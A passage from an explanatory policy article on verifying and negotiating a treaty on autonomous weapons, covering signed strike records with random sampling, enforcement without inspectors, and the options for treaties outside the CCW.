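If a protocol required a person to approve every target, inspecting the weapons would do little to verify compliance, because engineers could remove the approval step from the software soon after the inspectors left. Reading the code would help only if the army used the same version in battle, and governments are unlikely to show their code to rivals. Türkiye has stated on the record that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data.

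A captured drone can provide more evidence, as the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia did, but a missing antenna doesn't show whether someone chose the target before launch. Software that recognises people may be used to target them, but a well-designed drone also needs such software to avoid them.

A treaty could instead prohibit the ability to attack without approval, much as the September definition depends on what a weapon can do. This would not solve the problem, because many drones with terminal guidance already have the necessary camera and computer. A ban on everything that a software update could make autonomous would cover many weapons whose targets people now choose, but armies could easily evade a ban that covered only the software installed on the day of the inspection.

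Records of attacks offer a better chance of checking whether a human approved each strike. Each weapon system could store the picture shown to the operator, the time and the operator's response, with a digital signature that would expose later changes. Investigators could then ask for the records of a random sample of strikes. They would have to identify the strikes themselves before sampling, since a government could leave incriminating ones off its own list. If 5% of all strikes lacked approval, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them.

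Even a genuine record would not prove that the operator had looked carefully, and a government at war would hesitate to release pictures that show what its sensors can see. So records are likely to be more useful to a country's own courts and parliament than to its enemies.

Many rules of war work without inspections. Nobody checks every unit to see whether soldiers spare their prisoners, and the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors. Armies follow such rules because of training, orders, and fear of prosecution or retaliation. A rule requiring a human to confirm each kill could work similarly where breaking it brings little advantage. It would be least reliable on a front where jamming cuts operators off from their weapons, because an army there could gain many extra hits by secretly breaking it.

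A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be somewhat easier to monitor, because manufacturers advertise what their products can attack and soldiers have to train with them. If a drone repeatedly attacks lone soldiers in places where no radio signal or cable could reach it, that is also evidence of a violation, though not proof. But a weapon that officially targets only vehicles might need only a new target profile to attack people.

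### A treaty without the largest military powers

States that want binding rules can negotiate them outside the CCW. Willing states could hold a separate conference, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Stop Killer Robots has identified the General Assembly as a possible forum. In either case, no single state could prevent the others from writing a treaty.

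Panama has suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough to call one. But if the conference kept the CCW's practice of deciding by consensus, Russia could still block the result.

A treaty made outside the CCW would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined, and their opposition in November suggests they would not. None of the nuclear-armed states has joined the nuclear ban, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined the landmine treaty. In 2021, diplomats warned that it would be of little use for dozens of countries to ban autonomous weapons they did not produce.

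The landmine treaty also shows that members can come under pressure to leave when an enemy stays outside. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined it but later withdrew because they wanted the option of using mines against a Russian invasion. Ukraine could face the same pressure if it gave up autonomous weapons that target people while Russia kept them.

Widely accepted rules can in time become customary law, which binds even states that never signed the treaty. But a state can exempt itself by objecting persistently while the custom is forming. This may be why Türkiye said in September that joining the consensus did not mean it accepted the text as settled customary law.

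A protocol negotiated within the CCW would bind only the states that chose to join it, although a state that helped write it would be more likely to join. South Africa wants binding rules but opposes moving the talks elsewhere, because separate forums could deepen the divisions between states. Supporters of a treaty therefore have to choose between a weaker text that the major powers might join and a stronger one that they probably would not.

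A stronger treaty could still affect the market. Most armies that want autonomous weapons will buy them or import the parts, as Libya's factions did with their drones. If the roughly 95 states that support a treaty joined one that banned buying, selling and transferring autonomous weapons that target people, manufacturers elsewhere would lose potential customers. The treaty would not stop Russia from using such a weapon in Ukraine, but it could make the weapon harder to sell to other countries at war.
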